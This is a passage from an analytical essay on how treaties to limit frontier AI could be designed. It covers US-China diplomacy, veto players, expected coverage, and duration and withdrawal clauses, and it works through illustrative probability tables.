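Each use of the channel will also require new decisions. A developer has to tell its government about an incident, the government has to decide to warn its rival, and the rival has to respond. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two ministries had a telephone link for such incidents.

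*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, shortly before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It adds that in September Trump was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

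After the meeting, Bessent announced a commitment on a different subject, military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The pledge extends a 2024 agreement between President Biden and President Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

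The Chinese account is less definite. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither a joint pledge on military AI nor an exchange of testing practices. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement that neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account confirms, and it is a brief item from a news aggregator. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

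The two countries are still far from a binding limit, as they have not agreed on a threshold, inspections or any consequence for a breach. Design A would require both leaders to consent to an actual limit, followed by action from Congress, China's legislature and both countries' developers. The leaders' consent already looks doubtful. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad.

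The talks could still make a limit easier to negotiate later. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1955, so the hotline contributed little, if anything, to the treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

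### Comparing a small agreement with a large one

An agreement's *expected coverage* is its chance of success multiplied by the share of frontier development it would limit. If each clearance has a 90 percent chance, Design A succeeds 53 percent of the time and Design B 12 percent. Design A therefore has the higher expected coverage if it would limit more than 23 percent (12/53) as much frontier development as Design B.

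In general, the break-even share is *p* raised to the number of extra clearances the larger agreement needs (14 here). This share varies greatly with the assumptions.

| Assumption about the clearances | Share of B's activity that A must cover |
|---|---|
| Independent, 90% each | 23% |
| Independent, 95% each | 49% |
| Independent, 99% each | 87% |
| Shared political climate, 90% on average | 86% |

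The United States and China have most of the leading developers, so Design A would easily pass the first test and probably the second. It might fail the remaining two if the other six countries in Design B also did substantial frontier development. The case for starting small is strongest when refusals are common and unrelated.

Negotiators can also treat Design A as the first stage of Design B. If the probabilities stay the same, the chance of getting all 20 clearances is still 12 percent, but in another 41 percent of cases the two powers have a working agreement instead of nothing. The first stage may change the later probabilities, because other countries might join to keep their access to chips or might prefer to free ride.

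### When one outside developer can cause the harm

Expected coverage is a good measure of an agreement's benefit only if limiting 80 percent of frontier development removes 80 percent of the danger. This may be roughly true of accidents that harm only a developer's own customers, but not if a single developer can cause a worldwide catastrophe.

Suppose ten developers can train dangerous models, and each, if unrestricted, has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. An agreement that fully controls eight of them leaves the other two unrestricted.

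| Chance that each unlimited developer causes a catastrophe | Total risk with no agreement | Total risk with eight limited | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 19% | 71% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 75% | 25% |

Coverage is a reasonable guide to an agreement's benefit when each developer is fairly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but if each is very dangerous, most of the benefit comes from controlling the last few.

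This can cancel the advantage of a small agreement. Suppose Design A limits eight of the ten developers and Design B limits all ten. If each clearance has a 90 percent chance of being granted, expected coverage is 43 percent for A and 12 percent for B. But if each unlimited developer has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is nearly the same, at 87 percent when negotiators pursue A and 88 percent when they pursue B. If each unlimited developer's chance is 60 percent, B, even though it fails far more often, becomes the better choice.

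These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true chance for any developer. They also leave out time. Developers outside the agreement may be years behind, and a limit on the leaders could give everyone longer to improve safeguards or persuade the others to join. Scher and colleagues expect a halt by the United States and China alone to last a couple of years, which would help only if people used the time well. A limit could also push researchers and investment towards countries outside the agreement.

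### What vetoes protect

A government that objects to a rule but can no longer veto it may instead obstruct inspections, delay the domestic law needed to implement the rule, or break it in secret. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a country is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs. Removing vetoes to make an agreement more likely to enter into force may therefore reduce compliance.

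Consent also affects whether other countries regard an agreement as legitimate. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. A US-China accord could still restrict other countries in practice, for instance by cutting off their supply of chips. Governments that had no say in the accord might see it as two powers protecting their lead, and would then have less reason to report a hidden data centre or to stop developers from moving to their countries.

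Vetoes can also block badly designed AI treaties, which could create a false sense of safety, expose secret information or give one powerful institution control of dangerous models. Suppose 20 percent of proposed treaties are harmful, and each independent reviewer blocks half of the harmful ones and 10 percent of the good ones.

| Independent reviewers | Proposals that pass and are good | Proposals that pass and are harmful |
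|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| One | 72% | 10% |
| Two | 65% | 5% |
| Three | 58% | 2.5% |

In every 100 proposals, the first legislature to review them stops 10 harmful treaties but also blocks 8 good ones. The third stops only 2.5 harmful treaties and blocks more than 6 good ones. A second or third legislature may therefore be worth keeping only if a harmful treaty would do much more damage than a good one would prevent. A legislature that votes as its government wishes blocks no additional treaties, harmful or good.

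Political scientist Yonatan Lupu concluded in *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements* (2015) that human rights treaties improve governments' behaviour more in countries with more legislative veto players. One likely reason is that veto players make existing policy harder to change. Before ratification they can block a new limit, but once the limit is law, a government that wants to escape it needs their consent.

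This finding is compatible with Poirier and Hoffman's report of no measurable average effect for human rights treaties, because an average can hide differences between countries. It is less certain that vetoes cause the better compliance, because a government that expects a hard ratification fight may join only treaties it already intends to keep. An AI treaty also requires governments to supervise private companies, which takes new laws and budgets that the same veto players could block.

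### Agreements that one leader can end

As with the Paris Agreement, President Obama joined the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran without asking the Senate to ratify it, and President Trump left it on his own authority in 2018. Its supporters in Congress had no vote they could use to protect it.

Senate consent does not fully solve this problem. In 1972 the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, by 88 votes to 2. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002 without another Senate vote. A treaty lasts longer if leaving it also needs a clearance. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the senators voting or a new act of Congress, though no court has yet tested it. A domestic law limiting AI training would give similar protection, since it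 would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

An accord that is easier to obtain can therefore provide less protection over time. Suppose an accord between two leaders has an 81 percent chance of success and then a 15 percent chance of ending each year, while a treaty with Design A's six clearances has chances of 53 percent and 3 percent. Over the first ten years, the accord would last an average of 3.7 full years and the treaty 4.5, counting failed attempts to reach an agreement as zero. Over the first five years, the accord would average slightly more than the treaty, at 2.6 full years against 2.4.

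### Duration, renewal and withdrawal

In a July 2026 paper, Finke examines how a limit on AI should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training compute, while some other countries still have a modest ability to develop frontier AI. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties Finke reviewed specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its aim. They mainly covered withdrawal by individual members.

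Finke compares several conditions for loosening the limit by how accurately they would reflect the danger, how easily everyone could verify them, how much control they would leave to each country, and whether earlier treaties had used them. A fixed date is easy to verify, but its arrival is weak evidence that AI has become safer. Developers can also prepare for it, for instance by buying chips in advance so they can start large training runs the day the limit ends. Progress in safety research would reflect the danger more accurately, but experts do not agree on how much progress is enough.

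Finke recommends combining the two. The limit would last five years and apply from the start, whereas an ordinary framework convention postpones limits. During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it.

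Renewal could be difficult. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 parties. If all had to accept an extension and each independently had a 95 percent chance of doing so, the chance of success would be 18 percent. If only the United States and China had to agree, it would be 90 percent. Finke similarly suggests designating a smaller group of signatories whose agreement is enough to relax the limit.

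Drafters can also choose a safer default. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. The conference could not choose to let the treaty lapse, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. New START had no such rule and expired. Some governments would hesitate to join a limit on AI that a majority could extend against their will, so an agreement with this default could lose some clearances at the start.

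A right to withdraw may win some of them back. Finke would let a party leave with four months' notice after "extraordinary events". The main example is a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have roughly that long to respond. Finke cites an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 72 percent of which required at least four months' notice.

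The short notice also helps a member that wants to cheat. It could prepare a data centre in secret and then give notice, leaving the others four months to react. North Korea, which Finke discusses, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Including the countries that do have a realistic chance from the start would add clearances, but could also remove the main reason for letting members leave.

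### A checklist for each clearance

A designer can take the clearances one at a time and ask these questions in order:

1. **Would the limit still reduce the danger without this actor?** If not, keep the clearance. An agreement that avoids it will succeed only on paper.
2. **Does the actor ever refuse what the others accept?** If not, leave the formal vote in place, because removing it would not improve the odds.
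3. **Does the clearance protect the agreement later?** Keep a legislature's vote if it produces a law that the next leader cannot repeal alone, or if the legislature is likely to find serious mistakes.
4. **Will the same actor have to decide again soon?** Merge the decisions if the actor is likely to accept the whole package. Separate any item that could sink the rest.
5. **Is the actor missing information that will exist later?** Postpone the decision, but apply a temporary limit in the meantime and specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.
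6. **Is the decision a routine technical update?** Delegate it, or let it take effect unless enough states object. Limit how far an update can go without new consent.
7. **Could the actor obstruct the agreement after losing its veto?** If so, remove the clearance only if inspections, chip controls or some benefit of membership would give the actor a reason to cooperate.

After each change, the designer should recalculate the agreement's chance of success, the danger that would remain outside it, and how long it is likely to last.
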